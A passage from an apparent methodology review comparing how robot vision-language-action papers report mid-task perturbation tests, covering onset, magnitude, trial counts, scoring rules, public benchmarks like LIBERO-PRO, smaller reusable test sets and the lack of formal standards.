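|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | The target's "state" | Blurred or foggy images, lights off, or a mesh over one camera | The target's position |
| Onset | While the policy runs | A fixed planning step, about 30% into a typical successful run | After the robot starts |
| Magnitude | Not stated | Exact settings for blur and fog, none for the room's darkness or the mesh | Not stated |
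| Delivery | Human operator | Software for blur and fog, an operator for lights and mesh | Not stated |
| Undisturbed control | For two of the three policies | For the unadapted policy | Not stated |
| Query interval | Not stated | 25 of 50 predicted actions | 5 actions, given for simulation |
| Time limit | Not stated | Not stated | 280 steps, given for simulation |
| Success rule | Reaching the grasping position, and finishing in one attempt | Points for each completed step | Completing the task |
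| Number of trials | 20 per policy | 20 per task, disruption and method | 40 per task |

None of the three papers reports how far the disturbed scene was from the policy's training data, or whether the testers excluded or repeated any runs.

*VLA-Corrector* gives no success rate for undisturbed runs, so readers can't tell how much moving the object reduced success or what share of that loss the monitor recovered. After the object moved, the robot succeeded in 88.3% of runs with the monitor and 82.5% without it. If each method had 40 trials on each of the three tasks, these are 106 and 99 successes out of 120, and Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.27.

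Lee and colleagues include two details that another laboratory could easily miss. The robot pauses for three seconds while the operator switches off the lights or covers the camera, so the arm is not moving during the change. The disruptions also start when the policy plans new actions, so the robot has no old actions to finish before the policy receives a disrupted image. A disruption at a random moment could leave up to 24 old actions to finish.

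Their scoring rule also affects how large the improvement looks. In the drawer task, touching the block earns 0.3, placing it in the drawer another 0.3 and closing the drawer 0.4. With their method, average progress across the three tasks and four disruptions rose from 0.49 to 0.61. The unadapted policy completed the task in 21 of 240 runs (9%) and the adapted one in 47 (20%). The method helped by either measure, but the success counts show that the robot still failed in most runs. Because the paper reports both the points and the success counts, readers can choose the measure that matters to them.

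Few papers give a figure for the operator's influence on results. Huang, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *HiFun*, trained robot hands to use tools such as a power drill and a pipette. Three operators trained and evaluated the six tasks, and their final success rates differed by about 2 to 3 percentage points. Each task had 50 trials, so a single trial changes the success rate by 2 points. This is encouraging, but the policies succeeded in 98.3% of trials on average, which left little room for operators to differ. The same people also trained and tested the robot, whereas Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that different people demonstrate and evaluate a task.

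### What recent simulated tests state

Simulated tests usually describe the perturbation more precisely, because a program needs exact instructions to apply it. The next table compares four simulated tests, including the simulated parts of two papers from the previous table.

| Item | Lee and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Pakdamansavoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Random, 30–70% of the way through an undisturbed run | Not stated | Gripper within 18 cm | Six rules, mostly 6 cm |
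| Magnitude | Settings for five kinds of image damage | 10 cm shifts of the object and the goal | Two fixed settings per kind of change | 6 cm for most block moves |
| Persistence | To the end, with a temporary version | Not stated | To the end | To the end, with a temporary version |
| Control runs | Undisturbed; damage from the start | Undisturbed | Undisturbed; camera shift from the start | Undisturbed; change from the start; null control |
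| Query interval | 8 actions | 5 actions, or 3 during recovery | Each policy's usual setting | 1 to 20 actions, by policy |
| Number of trials | 200 per kind of damage and method | 1,000 per condition | 8,000 pairs per policy | 1,526 cases per policy |

*VLA-Corrector* doesn't state when its simulated shifts happen, so readers can't tell whether the object moves during the reach or is already in its new place when the robot starts. The size of the shift is also ambiguous. Song and colleagues displace the "XY coordinates by 0.1 m", which could mean 10 cm in total or 10 cm along each axis, for a total of 14 cm.

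The paper should also label its headline figure with the test condition. Its introduction reports that "standard LIBERO success" improved from 70.9% to 82.6% (the results table gives 70.7% for the first figure), but these scores are for the condition that combines noisy actions, a shifted object and a shifted goal. Without perturbation, the original policy succeeded in 93.7% of runs, and the recovery method raised this only to 94.2%. A reader who took the headline to describe ordinary LIBERO runs would greatly underestimate the original policy.

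A detailed description of image damage can still leave out which cameras it affects. Lee and colleagues blurred images from both the main and wrist cameras, while LIBERO-Plus, from which they took the settings, damages only those from the main camera. With Gaussian blur at the same strength, SmolVLA succeeded in 25% of runs when both cameras were blurred and 43% when only the main one was. A team that copied the blur settings but blurred only the main camera would conclude that the policy was much more robust than Lee and colleagues found.

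Their results also show how much the onset can affect the apparent benefit of a method. Their method raised SmolVLA's success by 16.5 percentage points when the damage began 10% of the way through the task, by 8.6 points when it began at 75%, and by only 0.4 points when it was present from the first image. This is expected, because the method needs some actions that the policy planned before the damage, but a report that gave only the 16.5-point gain would suggest a much more general improvement.

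The two settings that Zhang and colleagues use for each kind of change can also give very different scores. For π0.5, success after a camera shift differed by 35.6 points between the two. The settings were tested on different starting scenes, which may explain part of the gap. A report of a camera-shift result should therefore state both the setting and the list of cases.

### When the code is public but the test is still ambiguous

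Publishing the code removes many of these problems, but teams can still run it differently. LIBERO-PRO, from which Zhang and colleagues took 2,400 of their 8,000 cases, is a public benchmark that changes LIBERO's tasks at reset. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, evaluated their policy on LIBERO-PRO and found several choices that affect the scores.

LIBERO-PRO has two tests of changed object positions. One swaps the places of fixed pairs of objects, and the other moves an object by increasing distances. The public leaderboard uses the swap test, and none of its entries reports the distance test. On the LIBERO-Object tasks, *RageVLA*'s policy succeeded in 94% of swap runs and 86.5% of runs with the target moved 28 cm. A paper could report either result as "success with changed positions".

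The source of the instruction matters even more. One part of LIBERO-PRO asks the robot to do a different task in a familiar scene. The leaderboard gives π0.5 an average of 1% on this part, but an independent team measured 26% when the policy received its instructions from the file that defines each altered task, which Singh and Kanjilal also use. *RageVLA*'s policy scores 52%, so its lead over π0.5 is 51 points by the first figure and 26 points by the second. The two evaluations of π0.5 may have differed in other ways too. *RageVLA* is not an independent source for this comparison, but it discloses the less flattering figure.

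If a test changes the instruction mid-task but the program still shows the policy the old one while the judging function checks the new goal, a policy that follows instructions perfectly will fail. The report should print both instructions word for word and give the step at which the policy first receives the new one.

LIBERO-PRO also has no released files for its changed environments. Singh and Kanjilal generated the environments with the benchmark's own program, but a team using other settings could get different scenes. Releasing the generated scenes along with the program avoids this.

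The overall score can also hide such differences. OpenVLA averages 52% on LIBERO-PRO although it solves none of the tests with changed positions or tasks, because it does well when only the objects' appearance or the instruction's wording changes. Averaging scores for moved blocks and changed lighting in a mid-task test could be just as misleading, so the report should give the score for each kind of change.

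### Smaller test sets that others can reuse

A complete report is of little use to a laboratory that lacks the time or machines to repeat the test. Zhang and colleagues' full benchmark requires 16,000 rollouts per policy. Lite, an 800-case subset whose results stayed within 2.4 points of the full set, requires 1,600. If a rollout takes 30 seconds on one machine, the full benchmark takes about 133 hours and Lite about 13.

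The Lite cases were chosen without looking at any policy's results, and they keep the same proportions of each kind of change and each source benchmark as the full set. Choosing cases after seeing the results could favour the policies that happened to do well on them. The list is fixed, so two teams that use Lite run the same 800 cases. If each team drew its own 800 at random, differences between the draws would add to the differences between the policies.

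Lite is less suitable for reporting results on each kind of change separately, because it has only 100 pairs per kind. If a moved target turns a success into a failure in 28% of pairs and a failure into a success in 3%, the net loss is 25 points. The standard error of that loss is about 5 points with 100 pairs, compared with 1.6 points with the full set's 1,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues keep the full set for such comparisons.

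A physical laboratory can copy the idea with a short list of starting scenes and end positions for the block. Dong and colleagues used the same 20 scenes for every policy. Those scenes specify where the object starts but not where the operator moves it. A photograph of each start and end position, including a scale, would let another team rebuild the scenes.

### Formal standards

Official standards could settle some of these choices for everyone. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the engineering association IEEE, ASTM International and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish test methods in many fields. Wang and colleagues refer to classical standards and benchmarking work in robotics that measure accuracy, efficiency, stability and safety. A score for any of these does not specify when or how far an object should move during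 the task.

The papers by Dong and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Song and colleagues cite no formal standard for their perturbations. Each team chose its own onset, magnitude and success rule. A laboratory that wants to compare its results with theirs has to match each of those choices and ask the team about any the paper leaves out.
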